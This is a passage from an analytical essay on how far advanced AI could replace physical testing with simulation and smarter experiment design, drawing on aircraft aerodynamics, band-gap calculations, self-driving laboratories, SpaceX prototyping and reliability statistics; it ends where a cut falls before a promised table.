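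Separated flow matters most at the edges of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and angles at which an aircraft can fly. As the nose rises, lift increases until the air separates from much of the wing and the aircraft stalls. According to Aerospace America, a significant share of certification flight testing takes place in the high-lift part of the envelope. At the workshop before the 2024 one, several organisations accurately predicted the NASA design's maximum lift by computing the larger eddies directly. The comparison showed that the simulation had to include the shape of the wind tunnel.

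The 2024 results were less encouraging. In Reynolds-averaged simulations of the wing with its slats out, with and without flaps and engine, the scatter between groups' lift coefficients was 0.05 to 0.10 at low angles and 0.47 to 0.67 near maximum lift. Methods that compute the larger eddies had a scatter of only 0.06 to 0.19 near maximum lift, but the organisers would expect two wind tunnels to agree within about 0.01. They also noted that the scatter is "not going away over time". Adding a flap increased the disagreement among simulations, and between simulations and measurements, more than adding any other part did.

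The groups predicted changes in lift better than its absolute values. Their absolute values disagreed, but most groups found roughly the same trend in lift as the Reynolds number rose, and that trend resembled the preliminary measurements. This is useful to a company modifying an aircraft whose lift it has already measured, because it needs to predict only the change in lift.

NASA aimed to predict maximum lift within 5%. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts at a NASA meeting agreed there had been substantial progress but listed several remaining gaps, including the change from smooth to turbulent flow, separation on the flaps, surface roughness and the flexing of the aircraft. Wall-modelled simulations were often worse at low angles than averaged ones, which need less computing, so no single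 method was best at every angle. Most importantly for new designs, nobody had yet shown that wall-modelled simulations could make accurate predictions for a high-lift shape that had not already been used for validation. Many groups had spent years on one well-measured aircraft, and what they learned may not carry over to others.

Machine learning can improve a simulation's approximations, but most of the error may come from elsewhere. *General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I* (2025) tests a learned formula for airflow next to a surface on the same NASA aircraft and concludes that errors from outside the formula probably dominated the result.

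### The band gap of a crystal

A crystal is a simpler object than an aircraft. Its band gap is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, and it determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. Physicists know the equation that governs the band gap, the Schrödinger equation, and for a pure crystal there is little doubt about the inputs.

The difficulty is that every electron affects every other, so the solution must give a value for each possible arrangement of all of them. With $N$ electrons and $K$ grid points along each of three dimensions, that makes

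$$K^{3N}$$

values. One unit of table salt, a sodium atom and a chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Even a crude grid of ten points per dimension requires $10^{84}$ values, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe, and this is only to write the answer down.

A superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, would face the same limits on computation. Like physicists, it would need approximations, which give up some accuracy to save time. Knowing the laws of physics would therefore not be enough by itself to let it skip experiments.

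Density functional theory, the most common approach, works with the overall density of the electrons instead of every arrangement. It puts the interactions between electrons into one term that nobody knows exactly. Its popular PBE version predicts band gaps poorly. *The HSE Screened Hybrid and the Band Gap Problem* (Scuseria, 2026) gives PBE gaps of about 0.6 electronvolts (eV) for silicon, where the measured value is 1.17, and about 0.7 for zinc oxide, where it is 3.4. GW, a more accurate family of methods, calculates the energy needed to add or remove an electron.

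Standard density functional calculations take time roughly proportional to the cube of the system's size, and GW calculations to the fourth power. If a computer needs one minute for 100 electrons with the standard method and 100 minutes with GW, then 1,000 electrons would take about 17 hours with the standard method and nearly two years with GW.

| Electrons | Cheaper method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
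| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Real calculations quickly run into limits on computer memory and time. In *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025) wanted to test GW methods on 472 materials, but had to limit the more demanding versions to the 171 crystals whose repeating unit has at most six atoms. The most advanced version produced results for only 101 of these, mostly because the computers ran out of memory or time. The project took several million processor hours.

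On the 94 materials for which every method produced a result, the best GW version was off by 0.30 eV on average. HSE06, a popular refinement of density functional theory that needs more computation, was off by 0.82 eV. Extra rigour did not always improve accuracy. One elaborate version of GW systematically overestimated band gaps by about 15% and did worse than a simpler one, until a further correction removed the bias.

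No method in Scuseria's survey came close to 1% error across a broad range of solids. The best method's average error over 39 materials was 7% when it used a measured value of another property as an input, and 10% when it used a calculated value.

### Objections to the band-gap argument

A much more intelligent AI would not necessarily be stuck with similar errors. Protein folding once looked just as hopeless. Its underlying equations are also intractable, yet Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many proteins very well from known examples. The comparison is only partly fair, because AlphaFold had a huge stock of measured protein structures to learn from, and evolution tends to favour proteins that fold reliably. Clean measurements of band gaps are much scarcer, and an invented material has no evolutionary relatives.

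Another objection is that a problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases people care about. An engineer can choose a crystal from a family in which band gap calculations work, rather than having to predict the band gap of an arbitrary crystal. This seems to be the best objection, since it applies to engineering in general. But relying on such families restricts the designs an AI could choose without testing.

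There is also little reason to think that human physicists have already found the best approximations. Scuseria describes LAK, a recent functional (a formula for the unknown term) that is off by 0.18 eV on fifteen common semiconductors. HSE06 is off by 0.17 eV on the same set but needs a computationally intensive step that LAK avoids. On a broader set of 24 materials that includes many oxides, LAK's error is 0.80 eV.

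Machine learning has since made moderate accuracy possible with much less computation. In *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 752 materials to predict the difference between the bandgap from a fast calculation and the measured one, then used that prediction to correct the calculation. On a set of 132 materials, this reduced the average error of PBE from 1.13 eV to 0.41 eV. GW had an error of 0.28 eV but required at least 1,000 times as much computation. For materials a network had not seen in training, the error was 0.48 eV. The correction is least reliable for materials with wide gaps, such as magnesium oxide, where the original errors are larger than those the networks learned from.

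*RS-CIDER* (2026) presents a learned functional that imitates HSE06 without the slow step, so it saves time but aims only to match HSE06's accuracy. *Neural network backflow for ab-initio solid calculations* (2026) uses neural networks to compress the exact solution, which is enormous, and extends the technique from molecules to solids. Its tests include chains of hydrogen atoms, which are far from a typical engineering material. Learned functionals can also fail on unfamiliar chemistry. *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (2026) cites a study that found DeepMind's DM21 functional does not extrapolate to compounds of transition metals, a group that includes iron and copper.

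So the argument still holds for anyone who needs 1% accuracy on an arbitrary material, but it is now weaker for someone who needs a shortlist. Carvalho and colleagues looked at 73 materials with measured gaps between 1.0 and 1.5 eV, the best range for a simple solar cell. Their corrected values put only 31 of them in that range. A laboratory that used those values to make its shortlist would avoid many measurements but miss more than half of the good candidates.

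Part of the remaining error may come from the measurements. Published band gaps for cobalt oxide range from 2.1 to 5.43 eV. Among the materials in Carvalho and colleagues' collection with more than one published value, the typical standard deviation was 0.10 eV, while 1% of a typical gap is about 0.02 eV. Real samples contain impurities and differ in temperature and preparation, so even a perfect calculation for a pure crystal may not match the measured value.

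### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a neural network trained to predict a design's results without solving the underlying equations. It learns from many examples of designs and their results, which can come from simulations or measurements. Once trained, it is fast enough for a designer to try a huge number of variants. However, a network trained on simulation results will generally also reproduce the simulation's errors.

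Ashton and colleagues trained two such networks on their 1,800 aircraft simulations. They scored the lift predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

| What the networks had to predict | $R^2$ for lift |
|---|---|
| A random selection of cases left out of training | 0.99 |
| Slat and flap settings absent from training | 0.99 |
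| Larger slat and flap deflections than in training | 0.99 |
| High angles of attack after training on low ones | −2.9 and −18.3 |
| Stalled flow after training on other flow | −0.1 and −0.06 |

The networks worked well on new shapes but failed when the air behaved in a new way. A designer who saw only the first three rows would have had no warning of this. Training on all the angles made the networks much more accurate at the highest angle, though it remained the hardest to predict.

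The surrogates also needed many training examples. One network's error in surface pressure was about 4.5% with 1,260 training cases, 13% with 210, and 42% with 35. A company could afford to run 1,260 simulations but could hardly afford to build that many prototypes. Surrogates trained directly on physical tests are therefore most practical where tests are small and cheap, or where records of past tests exist.

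### Robots trained in simulation

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what a simulation predicts and what the real object does. It is easy to measure in robotics, because developers can train a robot's control software entirely in simulation and then run it unchanged on hardware. A simulated robot can get years of simulated practice in a few days without breaking anything. But the simulation has to assume values for friction, weight, motor delays and much else, and the software may learn to depend on values that are slightly wrong.

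Developers can reduce the gap between simulation and reality by randomly varying the simulated conditions during training, which is called domain randomization. The software then has to work under a range of conditions, which is more likely to include some close to the real ones. In 2018 OpenAI used this technique to teach a robot hand to turn a block to a series of requested positions. In trials capped at 50 positions, software trained with the variation reached an average of about 43 in a row in simulation and 19 on the physical hand. Software trained without it averaged about one on the physical hand.

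The variation closed much of the gap, but a sizeable one remained. It also meant the hand needed roughly 100 years of simulated practice instead of three. Unlike most products, robots have software that can sense what is happening and adjust. The nearest equivalent for a wing or a bridge is a safety margin that covers the unknown conditions, which usually adds weight.

### Laser fusion

Better-funded simulations can also be wrong for years. The National Ignition Facility in California uses 192 laser beams to compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel. Its goal was ignition, meaning that the fusion reactions release more energy than the lasers deliver to the target. Simulations had suggested that the facility would achieve this during a campaign that ended in 2012, but it fell far short. It succeeded in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy.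 Small imperfections in the capsules and uneven compression had mattered more than the early simulations allowed for, and researchers learned this largely by firing the lasers and measuring the results.

By 2022 researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which operates the facility, had switched to making predictions with a neural network trained on a large set of simulations and corrected using the results of earlier shots. Before the December shot, they put the chance of ignition at more than 70%. Researchers at the University of Rochester had already used a similar method on a smaller laser. They fitted a statistical model linking simulated results to measured ones, used it to choose new designs, and reported in 2019 that they had tripled the fusion yield.

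One correct forecast at 70% is weak evidence that a method is reliable. The December 2022 design closely resembled one that had produced about 1.3 megajoules the year before, so the prediction required little extrapolation from earlier results. The simulations before 2012 had to predict conditions that nobody had created in a laboratory.

### Familiar and novel designs

Simulation can usually replace many of the tests for a design that behaves like things people have already measured, but far fewer for one that does not. Familiar physics matters more than a familiar appearance. It can be safe to rely on simulation for an unusual flap setting if the air still follows the wing, but even an ordinary wing becomes hard to simulate as it approaches a stall.

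An AI designing the next version of an existing airliner might need few prototypes, because it could stay within well-tested conditions. A radically better design would probably have to leave those conditions and so need more design-build-test cycles, which would limit how much AI could speed up the project.

The rule has exceptions in both directions. Where the physics is simple or an accurate theory is practical to compute, a calculation can be trustworthy without a close precedent. Großmann and colleagues found their best method accurate enough to identify published band gaps that were probably wrong. In the other direction, the plain wing without slats or flaps was one of the more challenging cases at the 2024 workshop, although the organisers had chosen it as the simplest. Coleman and colleagues report that aircraft makers still meet aerodynamic surprises in flight tests, even after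 decades of building broadly similar aircraft.

The accuracy a designer needs also depends on how serious a mistake would be. A rough simulation is good enough to discard 90% of a list of candidate materials if a laboratory will test the rest, but not to design a part that has to work the first time.

Testing also widens the range of familiar designs. Each measurement in new conditions can correct the simulation for later designs, as the earlier laser shots did. A company with very capable AI might therefore do best to run more physical tests at the start of a programme, chosen for how much they would improve the simulation, so that it could run fewer later.

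## Choosing better tests and running them faster

Where engineers cannot trust a simulation, they have to run physical tests. AI can still shorten this work by choosing more informative tests, which reduces the number of cycles in the cycle model, $k$, and by running each test faster, which reduces the testing time per cycle, $t$.

### The argument that thought can replace tests

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a book about the danger of superintelligence. An entry in its online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, grants that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. As in Amdahl's law, waiting for experimental results would come to take up most of the time.

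But the supplement expects the real limit to be much weaker, because a fast thinker can use thought to save tests in at least six ways:

- Reuse old data, which may already contain the answer.
- Find a quicker test that is about as reliable.
- Run many quick but less reliable tests at once and pool the results.
- Combine several experiments in one and think harder to untangle the results.
- Build instruments that run the experiments faster.
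- Build a device that works whichever hypothesis is true, and skip the test.

Human engineers already do all of these things, so what matters is how much further a better thinker could take them.

The Hubble Space Telescope shows how useful old data can be. It went into orbit in 1990 with a slightly misshapen main mirror, because its makers had misassembled the instrument that guided the polishing. Two simpler instruments had detected the error before launch, but the makers dismissed those readings and trusted the more precise instrument that had guided the polishing. A better reasoner with the same measurements might have prevented three years of blurred images without any new test.

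A quicker test usually measures something slightly different. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* gives the example of a metal's hardness, which a laboratory can measure quickly and use to estimate tensile strength, the pull needed to break a sample. Within one family of alloys, hardness and strength usually rise together, but a hardness test cannot detect hidden pores that may cause the metal to snap. The paper proposes that an AI use the quick test when it can predict the strength confidently, and otherwise order the slow one.

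Combining many unreliable tests can give a reliable result. If each test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority result of 15 independent tests is right about 95% of the time, and that of 25 tests about 98%. However, the tests must fail for unrelated reasons. If all 25 are run on a rig that is warmer than the real environment, they can all be wrong for the same reason.

Combining tests also saves work. Suppose an engineer wants to know how three changes to a lock affect its life. Testing them separately, with four locks for each change and four unmodified locks, takes 16 locks. The engineer could instead build one lock for each of the eight possible combinations of changes. If the changes don't affect one another, this gives equally precise answers from half as many locks, because every lock gives information on all three changes. Statisticians have used such designs since the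 1920s, so industry already has part of this gain.

Designers can avoid waiting for test results by building a device that works under every hypothesis they are considering. But such a device is usually heavier, more expensive or performs less well, and it works only if one of those hypotheses is true.

### Einstein, the genome and space probes

The supplement also cites the history of general relativity. It says that the theory went eight years without a test on new data, until the solar eclipse of 1919, but that careful thinkers could already tell it was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, so the wait was less than four years. The eight years run from 1911, when he predicted how much the Sun's gravity should bend starlight. That prediction was half the right size. Attempts to check it during eclipses in 1912 and 1914 failed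 because of rain and war, and by 1915 Einstein had corrected it through theory alone.

This is good evidence that thought can sometimes replace new tests, but it also shows that one of the best physicists in history could be wrong by a factor of two before any test. The old data were also unusually good. Astronomers had identified the oddity in Mercury's orbit from observations going back to 1697, while a company that has just invented an alloy has no such record.

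The supplement's example of a device that works whether or not a theory is right is GPS. Engineers gave a test satellite launched in 1977 a clock correction that they could switch on from the ground. They ran the clock uncorrected for about 20 days, found that its drift matched relativity's prediction to within about 1%, and then switched the correction on. The switch let them launch before everyone accepted the theory, but they still ran the test. The supplement incorrectly describes the satellites as carrying one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not.

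The Human Genome Project made its tests faster and cheaper rather than running fewer of them. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and it took 13, a speed-up of 1.15 over the plan, though they had already assumed that reading DNA would become much cheaper. Better machines read the DNA faster, but the project still had to read it, and read most stretches several times to catch errors.

Engineers develop space probes with very few flights. They work hard to get each probe right before launch, and they fit it with general-purpose instruments that they can use for new experiments later. But they partly replace the missing flights with tests on Earth, where they shake, heat and chill the probe and run it in a vacuum. A major probe often takes most of a decade to develop. This example therefore suggests that engineers can run fewer of the most expensive tests, but not that they can finish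 a project faster by doing so. AI could shorten the years of analysis and catch mistakes such as the mismatched units that destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, but engineers would still need most of the ground tests.

### Letting each result choose the next test

Much of the saving from better thinking comes from adaptive experiment design, in which each result determines the next test. Suppose a lock maker can produce springs in 64 thicknesses, numbered from 1 (the thinnest) to 64, and wants the thinnest one that survives 50,000 turns of the key. Number 64 certainly survives, and each test takes a month.

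A fixed grid tests numbers 1 to 63. An adaptive search for the lowest number that survives starts in the middle, with number 32. If it cracks, the answer is between 33 and 64, so the next test is number 48. Each result halves the remaining range. If the answer is 41, the search tests 32 (cracks), 48 (survives), 40 (cracks), and then 44, 42 and 41 (all survive), which takes six tests instead of 63.

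The lock maker can also test several springs in each round. Three springs divide the range into four parts, and seven divide it into eight.

| Springs tested per round | Rounds | Total tests | Months with enough benches | Months with one bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 1 | 63 | 1 | 63 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With one bench, testing one spring at a time is more than ten times faster than the grid, but with 63 benches it takes six times as long. A method that needs a tenth as many tests therefore does not necessarily finish sooner.

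This search works because a thicker spring always lasts longer and each test gives a clear answer. Most engineering problems have several variables, noisy results and no simple order. Bayesian optimisation is a common method for these. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses the model to predict the outcome of each untested option and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. It then chooses a test that looks either promising or informative.

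Suppose the strongest glue so far holds 52 kilograms. The model predicts that recipe A will hold 52, with a standard deviation of 1, and that recipe B will hold 50, with a standard deviation of 5. One popular rule chooses the recipe with the highest expected improvement,

$$EI = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ Y - y_{\text{best}})\right]$$

where $Y$ is the uncertain result and $y_{\text{best}}$ is the record. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is 0.4 kilograms for A and 1.15 for B. The search tests B, which will probably turn out worse than A but has a better chance of beating the record by a lot.

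### How automated laboratories work

An automated or "self-driving" laboratory uses robots to carry out such a search. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which software selects an experiment based on current knowledge and translates it into instructions for the machines. The machines run the experiment, and the software analyses the result, updates its model and starts again.

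Part of the gain is that robots do more experiments per day. *Infrastructure First* (2026) reports that a person rarely manages more than about ten organic reactions a day, while one automated line can make up to 6,048 thin films a day. The ratio means little because the tasks differ, but few human laboratories could make close to that many films.

The rest of the gain comes from needing fewer experiments. Researchers measure this with the acceleration factor,

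$$AF = \frac{n_{\text{ref}}}{n_{\text{AL}}}$$

where $n_{\text{AL}}$ is the number of experiments that the adaptive search needs to reach a given performance, and $n_{\text{ref}}$ is the number that some reference method needs. In the spring example it is 63/6, or 10.5.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 33 published factors, mostly from materials science and chemistry. The factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. They tend to be larger when there are more variables, which is encouraging for complicated products.

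These numbers are hard to apply to a real project, partly because most of the comparisons are with random sampling, which is not how a competent engineer works. In a simple search for the best synthesis temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimisation needed ten. But in one comparison on battery electrolytes, random sampling was 1.3 times as efficient as a human.

The factor also depends on when researchers count a search as finished. One laboratory tested 600 versions of a plastic structure three times each, looking for the toughest. Its adaptive search was 18 times as efficient as the alternative method by one definition and 56 times by another, but the best structure it found was only about 1.2 times as good. Only seven of the 33 factors come from comparisons that ran new physical experiments for both methods. The others reuse old data or rely on a computer model,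 as the factor of 100 does.

The most informative comparison between an optimiser and people involved 50 expert chemists, who tried to improve the yield of a reaction with ten variables. Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher than the optimiser's. By the fifteenth, the optimiser had overtaken them on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. The chemists' knowledge helped them start well, but they were worse than the optimiser at keeping track of many results. An AI that combined both strengths ought to do better than either the chemists or the optimiser.

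### Experiments directed by language models

A language model has background knowledge like a chemist's and can also write and run statistical software. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with Bayesian optimisation on a simple physical task. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water, trying to match a target's absorption of light at three wavelengths. It made 48 mixtures per run, about one every five minutes.

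Claude matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimisation took 21 and 34 for the first two and failed to match the third within 48. The prompt did not tell Claude that it was mixing colours, so knowledge of dyes gave it little help. Some of the difference probably comes from the starting mixtures, because the Bayesian search began with 12 random ones, while Claude began with an equal mixture of all four liquids and then tried each liquid alone. Each method had only one run per target, and dyes mix in a fairly simple way that short equations from Claude could describe.

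Earlier models were much worse at this. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu gave open-source models shuffled results in place of the true ones, and the models performed just as well, which means they were not learning from the experiments. Classical search methods consistently beat them. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* found that combining a language model with Bayesian search beat Bayesian search alone on two benchmark problems, mostly in the early stages, which fits the pattern of the 50 chemists.

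AI models are still uneven at choosing experiments. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as chemistry agents, and the best scored 0.545 overall. Choosing successive experiments was among the hardest parts of the test, and the model that did it best ranked only twelfth overall.

The largest published trial connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, in a mixture of cell extract and chemicals. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 designed 29,527 different mixtures over six rounds. The best made the protein for \$422 per gram, compared with \$698 for the best mixture another group had published.

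Each mixture had to incubate for about 20 hours, so six rounds required at least five days of incubation, or about 3% of the six months the project took. In the remaining time, the laboratory processed 480 plates of samples, and staff changed stock solutions, ordered ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA and the cell extract. More robots and better preparation could probably make a project like this several times faster without speeding up any reaction.

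It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5, because results jumped in the fourth round, when the model gained access to the internet and the other group's paper and the improved DNA and extract also arrived. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that people had to improve the protocol and handle the ingredients, and that the trial covered only one protein.

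The trial also shows the risk of a quick substitute test. The laboratory screened mixtures in tiny wells, where less oxygen reaches the liquid than in a test tube. The mixture that was cheapest in tubes produced 0.29 grams of protein per litre in the wells, while another that cost \$8 more per gram in tubes produced 0.72. A team that relied on the wells alone would probably have chosen the more expensive mixture.

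Some laboratories report saving much more time. According to *The convergent laboratory* (2026), one group found a record-breaking catalyst in five weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks for ordinary work. The gain depended on chemists who inspected the model and edited it by hand.

### Disputed discoveries

A fast laboratory can also produce mistakes quickly. In November 2023 Gerbrand Ceder's group at Berkeley reported on its A-Lab, where robots mix powders, bake them and identify the products. According to Chemistry World, the group said the laboratory had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted in 17 days. The chemist Robert Palgrave soon objected that the analysis had serious problems, and he and Leslie Schoop of Princeton then examined the work in detail.

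A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays shows how atoms are arranged. Helix (2026) explains that an unfamiliar pattern may come from a new material or from a mixture of two known ones. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Ceder conceded that a human could analyse the patterns better.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues corrected the paper in January 2026. In *Author Correction*, they re-examined the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been in the training data. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the software that made the predictions, and not necessarily new to science. The corrected tally, which *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) gives as 36 of 57 targets, is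 still a good result for a machine that makes compounds on request, but it is much weaker as a claim of discovery. People took about two years to settle what the robots had made in 17 days.

A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, but when a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets a message and tries to fix it from bed. Checking the AI's explanations may be harder to automate than running the experiments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an experiment shows whether something happened but does not test the AI's explanation of why. The explanation needs its own test if an engineer wants to use it in the next design, but not if the engineer only wants a stronger glue.

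Better experimental habits can catch some of these errors. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang Mengran, 2026), published in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes an agent that Google connected to a laboratory robot. The agent seemed to have found an improved molecule in a screening test based on the protein myoglobin, but adding control samples showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The agent changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Controls use laboratory capacity, but running them takes far less time than a two-year dispute over results.

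### Rockets built to be broken

Another way to learn quickly, used in rocket development, is to build many cheap prototypes and accept that most will fail. In August 2008 SpaceX lost its third Falcon 1 when a little leftover thrust after engine shutdown pushed the first stage into the second. Engine firings on the ground had not revealed this thrust because air pressure at sea level masked it. SpaceX lengthened the pause before stage separation, and its next rocket reached orbit eight weeks after the failure. The redesign took almost no time, so faster design would hardly have shortened those eight weeks.

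SpaceX took the method much further with Starship, a far larger rocket. Between November 2019 and May 2020 it destroyed four prototypes of the upper stage in ground tests, one apparently because the test was set up incorrectly. From December 2020 to May 2021 it flew five prototypes to about ten kilometres, on average one every five weeks. Three crashed or blew up, another landed but exploded minutes later, and the fifth landed intact.

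Later flights in this series depended on the results of earlier ones. Low pressure in a fuel tank caused the December flight to crash, so engineers used helium to keep the pressure up. On the third flight, helium probably got into the engine and reduced its thrust, which caused a hard landing. SpaceX could not have run that test alongside the December one, because engineers added the helium system in response to the December crash. A much better designer might have foreseen the problem and saved a test cycle, since gas bubbles in fuel lines are a familiar hazard.

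The test cycles became longer as the hardware grew. The complete Starship flew 11 times between April 2023 and October 2025, about once every three months. By then it had not put a working satellite into orbit, although Elon Musk had hoped in 2019 to reach orbit within six months. Rapid testing therefore did not produce a finished rocket on anything like the original schedule.

SpaceX could afford this because each prototype cost little compared with the programme. Musk expected SpaceX to spend about \$2 billion on Starship in 2023, or roughly \$170 million a month. Outside estimates put a complete prototype at around \$100 million. At those rates, a month of extra analysis to save one prototype costs more than the prototype. SpaceX also kept costs down by using stainless steel, which Musk priced at \$3 a kilogram against \$135 for carbon fibre, and by welding much of the early hardware outdoors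 and in tents.

NASA could not have developed its Space Launch System this way. The agency's inspector general estimated that each of the first four launches would cost \$4.1 billion, including the crew capsule. NASA relied on analysis and ground tests instead, and the rocket succeeded on its first flight in November 2022, about six years late. Losing prototypes is also unacceptable when people are on board or live under the flight path. The approach works best for cheap hardware without a crew, such as the drones that Ukrainian manufacturers revise quickly and repeatedly.

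SpaceX found an even cheaper source of tests when it learned to land the Falcon 9 booster. Customers had already paid for each launch, and the booster would otherwise have fallen into the sea, so the company could crash one after another at little extra cost until the first successful landing in December 2015. AI could plausibly help a good deal in finding tests like these, which come almost free with other work.

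If AI can do a month of analysis in an hour, the company has less reason to fly and break one prototype after another to find faults that the analysis would catch. As with the lock's barrel, though, it has more reason to build several versions at once.

### Robots and the supply of tests

More test capacity requires benches, instruments, prototypes and people to operate them. AI could begin by making better use of existing capacity. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes an agent that creates the controls and robot skills an experiment needs, work that usually requires specialist engineers. Its robots carried out a 19-stage experiment to make tiny light-emitting crystals in 96 wells, although the samples still had to spend eight hours at 60 °C.

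Output rises a little less than in proportion to the number of experimenters, even when the experiments are computations. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten AI agents running trials in parallel completed about eight times as many per hour as one agent. The shortfall would probably be larger in physical laboratories because of queues and shared instruments.

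A much larger increase would require robots that build robots, along with the factories and test equipment they need. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that this will follow a period in which AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. It guesses that such direction could raise physical output about tenfold, a figure reached by multiplying several uncertain gains, such as bringing average workers and firms closer to the best ones and moving office workers into manual jobs. But AI direction needs no new machines, so test laboratories could benefit early.

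Forethought estimates from two calculations that, once robots can do all the physical work, their number could at first double in about a year with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour. The most recent doubling took six years.

One Forethought estimate starts from existing factories. In 2022, US manufacturers produced \$2.60 of value for every \$5.40 of physical capital they used. If all of that output were new capital, they could replace their capital stock in about two years. Forethought then assumes that superhuman AI management would make the factories two to four times as productive, cutting the time to about a year or less. It also assumes that running the factories day and night would roughly offset the cost of human labour.

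The weakest assumption is that factories could switch their output to robots and machine tools. Much of what manufacturers make is food, fuel, medicine and other goods that aren't production equipment. The calculation also leaves out the replacement of worn-out machines and the growth needed in mines, power stations and transport. But it also ignores that new machines would start producing before the whole stock had doubled, which would shorten the doubling time from two years to about one and a half.

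The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about \$40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do \$240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of \$100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years, because rapid growth would require new factories and building them quickly is expensive. Forethought then shortens the estimate to about a year or less, on the grounds that AI would replace the human thinking that makes up part of a robot's cost.

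This seems to be the weaker method, and Forethought gives it less weight. It combines the price of today's robots with the abilities of much better ones, and values their work at today's wages, which would fall if robots became abundant. Earning the price of a robot is also not the same as building one, which takes particular motors, chips and metals. Forethought's appendix ends by putting the initial doubling time at "a few years", noticeably longer than the one year in the main text. Its historical examples (solar panels, smartphones and electric cars) doubled about every two years while drawing on a much larger economy for parts and labour.

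If robots and test benches did double every year, going from one bench to 63 would still take about six years. An urgent project could avoid that wait by taking over benches from less urgent ones, as governments do in wartime. With enough benches, the lock maker could test all 63 springs at once and finish in one month instead of six. Each test would still take a month, and Trammell's limits on parallel research would still apply wherever engineers cannot list the options in advance.

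## Certification and proof of reliability

A lock maker can learn from a single failure that a spring is too thin, but showing a buyer that fewer than one lock in a thousand will fail takes a very long run of successful tests. Proving that a design is reliable can therefore take longer than developing it, even if the design was right from the start.

### How many trials a claim needs

Let $R$ be the reliability that the maker wants to prove, meaning the probability that the product succeeds in a single trial. If trials are independent, a product with exactly this reliability passes $n$ of them in a row with probability $R^n$, and a worse product is less likely to do so. To claim reliability $R$ with confidence $C$, the maker needs enough trials that a product no better than $R$ would pass them all with a probability of at most $1-C$:

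$$R^n \le 1-C$$

Taking logarithms of both sides, and remembering that $\ln R$ is negative, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

For 90% reliability at 95% confidence, this is −2.996 divided by −0.105, or 28.4, so the maker needs 29 trials.

| Reliability to prove, at 95% confidence | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

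Showing with 95% confidence that a device works at least 99% of the time takes 299 trials without a failure. Each additional nine in the reliability target multiplies the number of trials by about ten, so 99.9% takes 2,995. A lock maker with enough test benches could run all 2,995 at once, but few governments would fire 299 missiles to prove that a new design works 99% of the time.

A product designed by a brilliant AI would need as many trials as one designed by a mediocre human, but would be much more likely to pass them. A product that fails half as often as the limit allows has less than a one-in-four chance of completing the trials without a failure. If it fails a tenth as often as the limit allows, the chance is about three in four. Better design therefore saves time by making it less likely that the maker has to fix a fault and restart the count.

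### Evidence from outside the trials

The formula ignores everything the buyer knew before the trials began. Suppose the buyer thinks that a lock is either sound, in which case it never fails, or has a hidden flaw that makes it succeed in only a share $R$ of trials. If the buyer starts with a probability $p$ that the flaw exists, then after $n$ successes in a row that probability falls to

$$\frac{pR^n}{pR^n + (1-p)}$$

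The table gives the number of successes needed to bring it down to 5%.

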